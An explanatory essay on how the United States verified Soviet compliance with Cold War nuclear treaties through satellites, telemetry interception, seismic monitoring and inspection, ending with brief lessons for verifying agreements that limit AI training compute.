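# Verifying Soviet arms control compliance through satellites and on-site inspection, and what carries over to AI

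## The treaties, the closed Soviet state and what had to be checked

Arms control verification means judging whether a state is keeping an agreement to limit its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with a series of nuclear agreements throughout the later Cold War. From 1972, American officials monitored Soviet compliance from outside Soviet territory using satellites, radars, listening stations and seismometers, which diplomats called "national technical means". From 1988, they also sent inspectors. Researchers have since studied this record to see whether similar methods could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI).

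### A closed state

The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that a Soviet analyst, by contrast, could learn about the United States from the defense secretary's annual report, the president's budget, congressional hearings, trade journals and frequent press leaks. The Soviet Union kept its military budget secret and had no free press to publish leaks. Early in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Soviet officers were reluctant to tell even their own diplomats about the weapons under discussion, and the Soviet delegation worked from American figures for Soviet forces. When it handed over official numbers in the late 1970s, the delegation's leader remarked that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history".

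The United States could get past some of this secrecy. William Colby, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that American intelligence had learned to do so over thirty years. SIPRI puts more weight on a political difference between the two countries. Only a handful of Soviet leaders had to be satisfied that the Americans were complying, whereas an American president needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and any senator with doubts could take them to the newspapers. American negotiators therefore wanted evidence that would persuade skeptics.

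Soviet officials saw requests for evidence of compliance as espionage. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it would give up its weapons only after the control system was in place. The Soviet delegate wanted atomic weapons banned first. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could photograph the other's territory. The photographs might well have calmed fears of surprise attack, but they would also have given American bomber commanders accurate Soviet targets, which they were short of at the time.

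### Three inspections or seven

In the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, this quarrel became a dispute over the number of inspections allowed each year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But an underground nuclear explosion shakes the earth much as a small earthquake does, so there would still be tremors that nobody could identify from a distance. American officials wanted to visit a sample of the sites. Their usual figure of 20 visits a year was a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such events annually.

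The Soviet Union offered three visits in 1960. According to Time magazine's chronology, it withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". After the Cuban missile crisis Khrushchev offered two or three, partly because of a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) corrected the figure and offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspection unnecessary and had conceded a few visits only to reach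 an agreement.

In February 1963 the United States reduced its demand to seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev still offered three, and in July he told the negotiators in Moscow that he would allow none. The negotiators dropped underground tests from the draft and finished within days. The August 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without inspections on the other's territory. Both countries continued testing underground.

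American officials had maintained throughout that the number of inspections was a technical matter, while Soviet officials called it political. The Soviets were closer to the truth. Better instruments explain part of the fall from 20 to seven, but Kennedy's administration treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating while the president was privately willing to consider six or even five. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both three and seven as judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A compromise on the number would not have settled everything, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

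Khrushchev also refused inspections because, as he wrote in his memoirs, inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, had guessed this in a July 1962 telegram, which the U.S. State Department later published. An inspector who found no trace of a nuclear test could still have learned something the Soviet leadership wanted to hide.

### What the agreements limited

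For the next two decades negotiators mostly limited things that they could check from outside. For example, the Heritage Foundation's 1980s paper *The Verification Issue* says that the SALT agreements counted launchers because satellites could see them, and left warheads uncounted because counting them would have required inspections that the Soviet government refused. In 1972 the two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other instruments. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* and Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) set out the main terms of the 1972 agreements and their successors.

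| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water (all banned) | From outside |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against long-range missiles | From outside |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles, frozen for five years | From outside |
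| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons (banned) | From outside as first signed, with a planned exchange of geological data |
| SALT II, 1979 (the United States never ratified it) | Missile launchers and heavy bombers, with a combined ceiling of 2,250; some changes to missile design | From outside, with a simple exchanged list of weapons |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Intermediate-range, ground-launched missiles (eliminated) | From outside and by inspectors |
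| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | From outside and by inspectors |

The INF Treaty was the first of these treaties to put inspectors on Soviet soil, at missile sites and outside a missile factory. Satellites and other instruments outside the country still supplied most of the information.

### From a measurement to an accusation

In ordinary use, "verification" covers three separate activities. The first is monitoring, which means collecting information on what the other side does. The second is verification in the strict sense, which means judging from that information whether the other side is keeping the agreement. The third is publicly declaring a violation, which is a political step and has consequences.

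An analyst might estimate from a seismometer reading that a test had a yield of 170 kilotons, with a wide margin of error, when the limit is 150. Officials must then decide whether measurement error could explain the excess, whether an extra 20 kilotons matters, and whether to raise it privately, denounce it or let it go. Woolf calls this evaluation essentially political, because the treaty text may be unclear and the evidence nearly always is. SIPRI gives SALT as an example. Three administrations reported good Soviet compliance, and President Reagan's then rejected the agreements on what SIPRI describes as the same evidence. Analysts did have new findings to argue about by 1983, but the change of government clearly mattered a good deal.

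### "Adequate" and "effective"

In the 1970s American officials considered a treaty "adequately" verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, early enough for the United States to respond. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, defended SALT II by describing a "double bind" in which cheating small enough to stay hidden would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to change the military balance would be detected in time.

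In *SALT II*, Milburn and Watman (1979) tried to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union could field a new missile secretly. It would have to hide the missile's development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage, its chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. The real chance could be higher, because the calculation treats the stages as independent, and a government that had worked out how to hide one stage might also hide the next.

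The Reagan administration thought the "adequate" standard was too lax. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that ignoring these violations would harm the United States politically. They asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch these smaller violations, and for treaties that left less room for ambiguous behavior. Supporters such as the Heritage Foundation took this to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection.

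In practice the two standards were much alike, as both depended on whether the United States would find a militarily significant violation in time to respond. When Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States seeing some sign of it.

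Much then depends on what counts as "significant". SIPRI discusses a proposal to stop making uranium and plutonium for bombs, whose drafters would have accepted monitoring that could catch secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That is one percent a year, enough material for at least 1,000 weapons annually, and Brown observed that a president who called this adequate would quite likely make the front page of the *New York Times*. SIPRI nevertheless concludes that military significance is the only workable standard, because treating every breach as equally grave creates more suspicion than a treaty can survive. This argument is persuasive for two states that already had thousands of warheads each, but it would be less so where a small secret advantage could decide the outcome.

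The test also does not settle whether anyone would respond to a violation. Many American critics accepted that the United States might detect one, but opposed the treaties because they expected it to do nothing.

### False alarms and missed violations

Officials verifying a treaty can raise a false alarm, accusing a state that complied, or they can miss a violation. With a given set of instruments, they can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

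Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, models the choice for a limit on nuclear tests. The inspecting state picks a measured yield above which it will protest. Let *x* be the chance that it protests when a violation has occurred, and *y* the chance that it accepts a lawful test. The rate of missed violations is then 1 − *x*, and the rate of false alarms 1 − *y*. Lowering the line for protest raises *x* and reduces *y*. The other state compares what it can expect from each course, and complies if

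*y* × (value of complying in peace) + (1 − *y*) × (value of complying and being accused)

is greater than

*x* × (value of cheating and being caught) + (1 − *x*) × (value of cheating unnoticed).

Suppose, for illustration, that those four values are 6, 0, 2 and 10, in the order given. These numbers are invented. If the inspecting state catches 60 percent of violations and wrongly protests 5 percent of lawful tests, complying is worth 5.7 and cheating 5.2, so the other state complies. If the inspecting state lowers its threshold for protesting until it catches 80 percent of violations but also protests half of all lawful tests, the value of complying falls to 3.0 and the value of cheating to 3.6. Cheating is now the better choice, because a state that is often accused even when it complies gains less from complying. The model assumes that both sides know these odds, which real governments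 never do, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact figures.

A modest chance of detection may also be enough to deter cheating. SIPRI asks whether a network should have a 90 percent chance of detecting a secret test, or whether 30 percent would be enough to deter a government that feared exposure. In the early 1960s, some American experts made a similar argument for accepting Khrushchev's offer of three inspections.

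Missed violations are harder to study than false alarms because nobody can count them at the time. A false accusation is on record as soon as someone makes it, while a successful concealment may leave no record until someone confesses or opens the files. Skeptics of SALT liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI dismisses this as a tautology, which it is, but it is also a fair warning about the limits of the evidence.

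### Limits on AI

The question today is whether any of this would help to check an agreement to slow the development of AI. An AI chip is a processor designed to train and run large AI models, and a data center is a facility that houses, powers and cools such chips, often many thousands of them. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the capacity to perform it. A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and about 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts of electricity. An agreement might cap the number of chips in one place or the compute in one training run. It might instead require only advance notice and monitoring. Daley considers a bargain in which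 the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and accept monitoring of it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the stricter example of a rule requiring developers to stop training a model once its skill at cyberattack reaches an agreed level. Baker argues that the main foreseeable difficulties in checking such rules would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control, provided that engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets.

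## Counting missiles from orbit

Photographic satellites supplied most of the evidence the United States used to judge Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements. Engineers had built them to find Soviet weapons and estimate their capabilities. In the study *Breakout Warning*, Perry (1977) pointed out that no American reconnaissance satellite had been designed specifically for arms control. The Rand Corporation produced the study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It stayed secret until 2025, when the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, released it with parts blacked out.

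### Film and radio

Corona, the first successful American photographic satellite, returned film in August 1960. It took pictures for about a day and dropped the film to Earth in a capsule. Analysts in Washington might wait several more days to see the results. The early cameras could make out objects about eight meters across, roughly the length of a truck. Even so, two missions were enough to show that Soviet claims to be ahead in long-range missiles were false.

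Gambit followed in 1963. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, Corona covered large areas and located targets, and Gambit then photographed a few of them in enough detail for analysts to calculate a missile's range or a bomber's load. Hexagon, which replaced Corona, combined a wide view with much finer detail.

| Satellite | In service from | Smallest object it could distinguish | Area in view | How the pictures came back |
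|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corona | 1960 | About 8 meters at first | Wide | Film, in one capsule and later two |
| Gambit | 1963 | About 45 centimeters by 1970 | Frames 5 miles across | Film, in one capsule and later two |
| Hexagon | 1971 | About 75 centimeters | A strip 300 miles wide | Film, in four capsules |
| KH-11 (code name Kennen) | 1977 | Still classified | Still classified | By radio, almost at once |

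Film gave sharp pictures, but they arrived late, and each satellite carried a limited supply. A satellite typically returned a capsule of film about once a week, and its mission ended after the last one. Engineers had tried sending images by radio as early as 1961 with a satellite called Samos, but it could not resolve objects smaller than about 30 meters across. The KH-11, which recorded images electronically and radioed them to the ground, took nearly seven years to develop.

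Coverage also had gaps. Perry expected Gambit to be in orbit for about 120 days a year from 1977 and Hexagon for about 180. There had recently been 60 to 90 days a year, split into short stretches, when neither was in orbit. While Hexagon was in orbit, it passed over most places of interest daily. But clouds covered 60 percent of the Soviet Union on average, and the film cameras needed the sun well above the horizon.

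### From photographs to numbers

These gaps mattered little for missile silos. If each day had a 60 percent chance of cloud, independent of the day before, a site that a satellite passed daily would stay hidden for a whole week only about 3 percent of the time (0.6 to the seventh power). Cloudy days tend to follow one another, so the true figure is higher, but a silo takes many months to build and the digging changes the landscape. The gaps mattered more for missiles on trucks, which can move in one night.

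Analysts learned the layout, or "signature", of each kind of site and searched the wide-area pictures for it. They could then measure the details on Gambit's film. They also counted bombers at airfields and, as Milburn and Watman noted in *SALT II*, watched submarine yards and counted the hulls that came out. In October 1972 American intelligence estimated that Soviet forces had 1,527 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 516 launchers on submarines, and 195 heavy bombers and tankers.

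By then the analysts were confident enough to draw conclusions from what they did not see. A 1968 intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. The Space Review quotes a CIA history as reasoning that if such a missile had been there, Corona would have photographed it. Verifying a ceiling requires this kind of claim, because the inspecting side has to know that it has missed nothing large. Repeated coverage of the whole country can establish this in a way that a few excellent photographs cannot.

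Wide coverage therefore became a condition of the SALT talks. In spring 1969 the Nixon administration canceled Hexagon, then still in development, to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official, wrote papers showing that the American negotiating proposals all assumed Hexagon's photographs would be available. Nixon restored Hexagon and canceled a crewed reconnaissance station instead. NRO planners estimated that, in the worst case, a treaty would require six Hexagon missions a year instead of four, for an extra $96 million, mainly to search built-up areas for mobile defensive missiles twice every six months.

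### The bargain of 1972

The Soviet Union first proposed relying on satellites. In November 1961 it suggested using "existing national technical means" instead of inspections to detect nuclear tests. The United States accepted the idea for strategic weapons in 1968, but instructed its negotiators to also ask for visits to ambiguous sites. In 1970 the Soviet delegation rejected any form of on-site inspection unless it could refuse individual visits.

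The two sides settled on three promises, which they wrote in nearly identical words into Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement:

1. Each party uses its own national technical means to check compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".
2. Neither party interferes with the other's means when they operate in that way.
3. Neither party deliberately conceals things so as to impede verification of the agreement, although it need not change its current practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul.

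The United States proposed the second promise, and the Soviet Union supplied the phrase about international law. In *Breakout -- Part I*, a draft of a companion Rand study, Harris found that the promises gave less protection than their wording suggests. Both covered only the verification of these particular agreements. A government could legally hide any weapon the agreements did not limit, and they placed almost no restriction on interfering with a satellite while it gathered other intelligence.

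The phrase about international law was another weakness. Soviet writers had argued since 1960 that espionage from space was illegal, and Harris believed that the Soviet Union had never given up the argument. In the 1970 talks, Soviet negotiators said informally that "national means" did not include espionage, and gave the example of the U-2, the American spy plane that Soviet forces shot down in 1960. The Americans chose not to ask how satellites differed from the U-2. By then the Gambit satellites' photographs were about as good as the U-2's, so the answer might have been awkward.

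The exemption for current practices also protected some useful methods of concealment. Soviet crews had worked on missile sites at night and put solid covers over missiles since before 1972. According to Harris's main findings, released with Perry's study, both practices were permitted unless a later treaty banned them.

These objections are legally sound, but the bargain depended more on mutual interest than on law. The Soviet Union had come to rely on its own satellites to watch China and the Middle East, and an attack on American satellites would have invited one in return. Harris's draft acknowledges the argument that both countries' satellites had by then operated without interference for about 14 years.

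### Why nobody said "satellite"

Neither agreement uses the word "satellite" in these clauses, which refer instead to "national technical means", a euphemism. The NRO opposed any official statement that the United States operated reconnaissance satellites, a secret that officials called the "fact of". The secrecy was odd, since President Johnson had talked about satellite spying in 1967 and the Soviet Union tracked the satellites. President Carter officially acknowledged them in October 1978.

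Officials were more worried about the consequences of admitting that the United States photographed Soviet territory from space. If it claimed a right to do so, the Soviet government might feel obliged to dispute that right. Publicity might also reveal how good the cameras were. Perry describes a National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) policy, dating from about 1961, of withholding the extent of the program and concealing its quality entirely. In 1968, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected that an accusation based on satellite photographs alone would compromise the whole collection system.

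In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed that the United States build an open satellite, used only for checking treaties, and leave the secret ones out of the discussion. The government turned this down. The idea returned in the 1970s, along with a proposal for a satellite run jointly with the Soviet Union, and the NRO's *Background Paper on Arms Control Satellites* argued against both. The cheapest version would have released Hexagon pictures, blurred to a resolution of about five feet and cropped to hide how much ground the camera covered. A new satellite would have cost about $500 million to develop.

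The paper's main objection was legal. Once one satellite was officially assigned to verification, the Soviet Union could call all the others "espionage" satellites and feel entitled to interfere with them. It would also know exactly what it had to hide from. The blurred pictures would probably not prove a violation, so the government would still need its secret satellites while the public believed that the open one was verifying compliance. The paper warned that this could come to look like a "mass deception" of the American public.

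Secrecy about the satellites was already misleading people. Milburn and Watman, who had to work from public sources, said in 1979 that radar on the latest satellites had reduced the problem of cloud. According to Perry's secret study, the United States had orbited only an experimental radar satellite. Even officials inside the negotiations overestimated the satellites, and one NRO officer wrote that the agency's representative needed to "temper the optimism" of everyone involved. This secrecy seems a poor arrangement for a democracy deciding whether to ratify a treaty, because the people with the best reason to doubt the system were forbidden to describe it.

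### Rules written for a camera

Because satellites could count launchers, the 1972 Interim Agreement limited silos and submarine launch tubes but not missiles in storage. The National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* gives the text, which bases the submarine limit on the number "operational and under construction". Satellites could photograph submarines both in the shipyard and as they went to sea. A side could add submarine launchers if it retired an equal number of older land-based ones.

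This made the rules easier to check but less relevant. Harris observed that many of the factors that most affected the nuclear balance, such as warhead accuracy, fell outside the treaties because nobody could verify them. Even a visible quantity could be the wrong one to limit. The 1972 agreement allowed a silo's dimensions to grow by no more than 15 percent. Widening a cylinder by 15 percent without deepening it adds 32 percent to its volume (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32). According to Perry, the Soviet Union kept to the limit and replaced the SS-11 missile with the much bigger SS-19. The United States had declared that it would regard a missile 30 percent larger in volume as a breach, but the Soviet Union had never agreed to that.

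The hardest case was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The warheads sit inside the nose cone, hidden from satellites. In 1969 American officials considered banning MIRV tests, which would be easier to observe than MIRVs in silos. But a MIRVed missile releases several objects in space that fall back to Earth, and so did the satellites of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) when they returned their film. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO compared the weight, drag, propulsion and timing of the two and found no difference clear enough to write into a ban. The 1972 agreements did not cover MIRVs.

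SALT II used counting rules for missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). Under the treaty text in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, if a type of missile had ever flown with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even one carrying a single warhead. If a type of launcher had been developed and tested for MIRVed missiles, every launcher of that type counted too. American radars and intercepted test signals could show what a missile had done in flight, so nobody had to look inside the nose cone. By design, the rules counted some single-warhead missiles against the MIRV limit, because the alternative was to take the other side's word for what was in each silo.

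Aircraft needed a different rule because the same airframe can serve as a bomber or as a refueling tanker. SALT II excused an aircraft from the bomber count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicated it could not do a bomber's job. The difference had to affect function, as a missing bomb bay would, so new paint did not count. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker versions of a heavy bomber that the West called the Bison, and it promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

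The treaty applied a looser version of the same idea to cruise missiles, which are small, pilotless aircraft that carry a warhead. Those able to fly more than 600 kilometers had to look different from shorter-range types. Perry had already explained that appearance was a bad guide to range, because a larger fuel section could double how far a cruise missile flew, and the Soviet Union could test one adequately without flying it to its limit.

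The two governments also agreed on figures for November 1, 1978, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. The Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 576 of them for MIRVed missiles, as well as 950 launchers on submarines and 156 heavy bombers.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The rule on launchers failed at two missile fields in Ukraine, near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where old and new silos looked the same. In October 1972 American intelligence counted 120 launchers there for the SS-11, which was not MIRVed. The Soviet Union later installed MIRVed SS-19s in part of the two fields.

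In the mid-1970s Soviet negotiators agreed to count all launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 as MIRVed. But *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, written to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, reports that they wanted to treat two missile fields as a "special case". The Americans refused to rely on Soviet assurances about those fields. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, President Carter argued that every launcher there should count toward a new ceiling of 820 MIRVed land-based launchers, because nobody could establish with certainty which ones held MIRVed missiles.

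The Soviet Union gave way, and a common understanding attached to SALT II counted all intercontinental missile launchers in the two areas under the MIRV limits, whatever they contained. Based on the 1972 figure of 120 launchers, the two fields would have used up about a seventh of the 820 allowed. The Soviet side cared about such numbers. At the same stage of the talks, it was holding out for a separate ceiling of 1,250 on land- and sea-based MIRVed missiles combined, against Carter's 1,200.

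Another understanding, meant to prevent a repetition, required any launcher that either side built, converted or significantly altered in future to have external features showing whether it was for MIRVed missiles. Programs already under way were exempt. The state under observation was now responsible for building its weapons so that the other side could tell them apart.

### What the photographs left out

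Counting launchers revealed little about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Critics feared that it could store spare missiles and reload its silos after a first salvo. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* describes an exercise in which Soviet crews practiced reloading as many as forty SS-18 silos and moved the equipment from place to place. SALT II banned "rapid" reloading, but the article criticizes the ban as vague and says that a limit on launchers almost invited evasion.

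Satellite photographs could not show what a factory was producing because the roof hid the inside, as a data center's roof does today, and the Soviet Union had many large industrial buildings. American estimates of how many SS-16 and SS-20 missiles it had made came mainly from intercepted communications. Both missiles were mobile. The SS-20's range was too short for SALT to limit it, but it was nearly the same as an SS-16 with one stage removed, and Perry thought that adding a third stage could turn it into an intercontinental missile.

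Analysts sometimes had good photographs of a site and still did not know what it was. They needed information from an émigré to identify underground grain stores that American satellites had photographed for several years. Perry reports that the number of such "enigmas" had grown since 1970. Better cameras may have contributed by revealing more things that nobody could explain. Satellites later showed the outline of a large radar in Siberia clearly, but its purpose was also in question.

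The Soviet Union also learned to hide equipment from the satellites. Hexagon and Gambit usually flew in different orbits, so trackers on the ground could tell which was coming. By 1975 Soviet crews were leaving some equipment in the open for Hexagon and covering it when Gambit, which took sharper pictures, passed over. The NRO had once put a Gambit into an orbit typical of Hexagon and photographed things that the Soviets had previously hidden, but this trick worked best the first time.

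Perry concluded that the satellites were adequate for the agreements then in force, provided that the Soviet Union did not interfere with the satellites or hide more than it already did. He was much more worried about "breakout", a sudden deployment of weapons that a state had developed and stockpiled in secret. Any weapon that crews could deploy within nine months, after enough hidden preparation, could be used for breakout. The United States had only a small reserve of photographic satellites and no backup once it had used them. A satellite failure that looked like an accident might not raise an alarm.

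The public mood was more confident. Scientific American's *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (1979) held that the United States had ample means to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating. The two assessments differed partly because they addressed different questions. Counting silos under a ceiling is far easier than ruling out a secret stockpile of something that no treaty limits. Perry's scenario was also hypothetical, and the study offered no evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing it. But the study listed specific blind spots, most of which better cameras would not remove, and warned that the United States might have to ask again for on-site inspection.

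## Intercepted test signals and seismic waves

Satellite photographs showed how many silos the Soviet Union had, but not how much weight a missile could lift or how powerful an underground test was. American analysts estimated these from signals that crossed the Soviet border, which were radio transmissions from missiles in flight and tremors from underground explosions. The estimates had a margin of error, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration used them to accuse the Soviet Union of violations.

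### Listening to missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios telemetry, or measurements of its own performance, to the ground. Telemetry usually comes on 40 to 60 channels, according to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), and anyone with a suitable antenna in the right place can record it.

Milburn and Watman's *SALT II* lists the American equipment. Radars in Turkey and Iran watched launches from the Soviet ranges at Kapustin Yar and Tyuratam. Others in the Pacific, including one on Shemya Island in the Aleutians, tracked the missiles later in flight, and ships near the impact area tracked the warheads as they came down. Rhyolite satellites intercepted telemetry from geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Radar measured a missile's path, acceleration and approximate size. Telemetry added details from inside the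 missile, such as how fast the engines were burning fuel.

Analysts used these data to estimate throw-weight, which SALT II defined as the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more or heavier warheads.

An engine's thrust is roughly the mass of fuel it burns each second multiplied by the speed of the exhaust. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration that the missile's instruments record gives the mass the engine is pushing. In an invented example, a last stage about to burn out uses 40 kilograms of fuel a second and expels it at 2,500 meters a second, which gives a thrust of 100,000 newtons. If the acceleration is 50 meters per second squared, the remaining mass is 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 1,000 of those, the throw-weight is the other 1,000. The estimate is sensitive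 to small errors, because a 5 percent error in the fuel flow would change the total mass by 100 kilograms and the throw-weight by 10 percent.

### The loss of the Iranian stations

The United States lost its stations in Iran after the revolution of early 1979, a few months before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II. The stations were valuable because they were close to Tyuratam. The radio waves that carry telemetry travel in nearly straight lines, so a station can follow a rocket only after it rises above the horizon. From northeastern Iran, about 1,000 kilometers from Tyuratam, a rocket comes into view at an altitude of roughly 80 kilometers. From southeastern Turkey, some 2,000 kilometers away, it comes into view at about 330 kilometers, when most of its powered flight is over.

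Milburn and Watman thought the loss mattered more to military intelligence than to arms control. A general might want to know everything about a new Soviet missile, but an official checking a treaty needed to know only the features that the treaty limited. They argued that the remaining radars, together with infrared sensors on satellites, could still identify a new missile by its signature, and that ships could still count its warheads.

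This argument is fair for counting warheads but weaker for throw-weight, because one SALT II rule depended on a difference of 5 percent. Losing the Iranian stations also made the United States more dependent on its other sources of telemetry, and the Soviet Union could encrypt its telemetry.

### A partial ban on codes

Soviet engineers had been encrypting some telemetry channels since the mid-1970s. American officials wanted to restrict the practice, but for several years their negotiators had orders not to mention telemetry because the subject touched on secret intelligence methods. They pressed instead for limits on "deliberate concealment measures". According to The Washington Post, a Soviet negotiator finally used the word "telemetry", and after that the two sides could discuss it.

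The two sides compromised. Under the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each side remained free to transmit telemetry however it liked, including in code, but could not deliberately deny telemetry to the other "whenever such denial impedes verification" of the treaty. The text did not list the measurements that verification required.

*SALT Shakers* (Miller, 1985) gives two reasons for the rule's vagueness. Both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and a more specific rule would have required the United States to disclose what it could intercept. American negotiators also believed that the Soviet Union would never accept a complete ban. They conceded at the time that deciding when encryption went too far would be a "judgment call".

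Soviet encryption of test signals increased sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, suspected that Soviet officials increased it once the United States made clear it would not ratify the treaty. In the secret directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (White House, 1985), President Reagan found that the encryption violated SALT II. The Soviet government replied that the encryption was within the permitted range.

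The two sides argued about this in the Standing Consultative Commission, a confidential US-Soviet body that handled compliance questions. Soviet officials asked which channels the Americans needed. The American government refused to say, according to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), an interagency paper on instructions for the delegates. The refusal was understandable, since an answer would have revealed which signals the United States could collect and how it used them, and the Soviet officials were probably asking partly to learn about American intelligence. But without an answer, the Soviet Union could not know exactly what the rule required, even if it had wanted to comply.

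American officials made a more practical proposal, asking the Soviet Union to return to its practices of June 1979, when the treaty was signed. They had judged at the time that those practices left them enough information. The proposal gave Soviet engineers a standard they could follow without learning which channels mattered, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

### One new missile or two

The Soviet Union used its heaviest encryption on test signals from the SS-25, a single-warhead missile carried on trucks. The missile became the subject of a second accusation.

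SALT II allowed each side to test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. President Carter had first proposed a ban on all new types, which the Soviet Union refused, and the compromise left room for the American MX missile and one Soviet counterpart. Earle later called the provision only "a gesture" toward limiting the quality of weapons. The negotiators still had to define "new". They agreed that a missile was new if it differed from every missile flown before May 1, 1979, in any of these respects:

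- the number of stages
- the type of fuel, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, which carried several warheads, and declared it as its one new type. Early in 1983 it began testing the SS-25. Soviet officials called the SS-25 a permitted modernization of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s.

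The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, said the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one. The Soviet Union did not publish either missile's specifications.

The White House had a second argument in case anyone accepted the Soviet explanation. For an older type of missile with one warhead and a device for aiming it, SALT II required the warhead to make up at least half of the throw-weight, because a missile with more spare capacity could carry extra warheads. The Americans estimated that the SS-25's warhead made up less than half. By this argument, the missile broke the treaty whether it was a second new type or a modified old one.

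Akhromeyev's defense required large American errors. If the United States had estimated the SS-25's throw-weight at 1.5 times the SS-13's, and the true ratio was 1.05, the Americans would have had to be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both missiles, in opposite directions, or by a factor of 1.43 on one. A large error on the SS-13 was at least conceivable. According to a report Miller cites by the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, the United States had poorer information on the SS-13 than on more recent missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed few SS-13s, and had done so long before anyone was measuring to within 5 percent.

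A 1985 press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, put the new SS-25's throw-weight at twice the SS-13's. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that some analysts thought the SS-25 might fit through a loophole in the definition.

The two American accusations also seemed to conflict. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984), an advocacy paper, put the encrypted share of SS-25 test data at more than 90 percent. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret government report, which found that encryption had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new Soviet missiles. Yet the White House claimed "convincing evidence", from two years of testing, that the SS-25 was a new type. Both accusations could be true, because radar and the remaining open channels might have revealed a difference of 50 percent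 but not one of 5 percent. The American case was therefore the stronger one on the new-type charge, though outsiders had to take its central number on trust.

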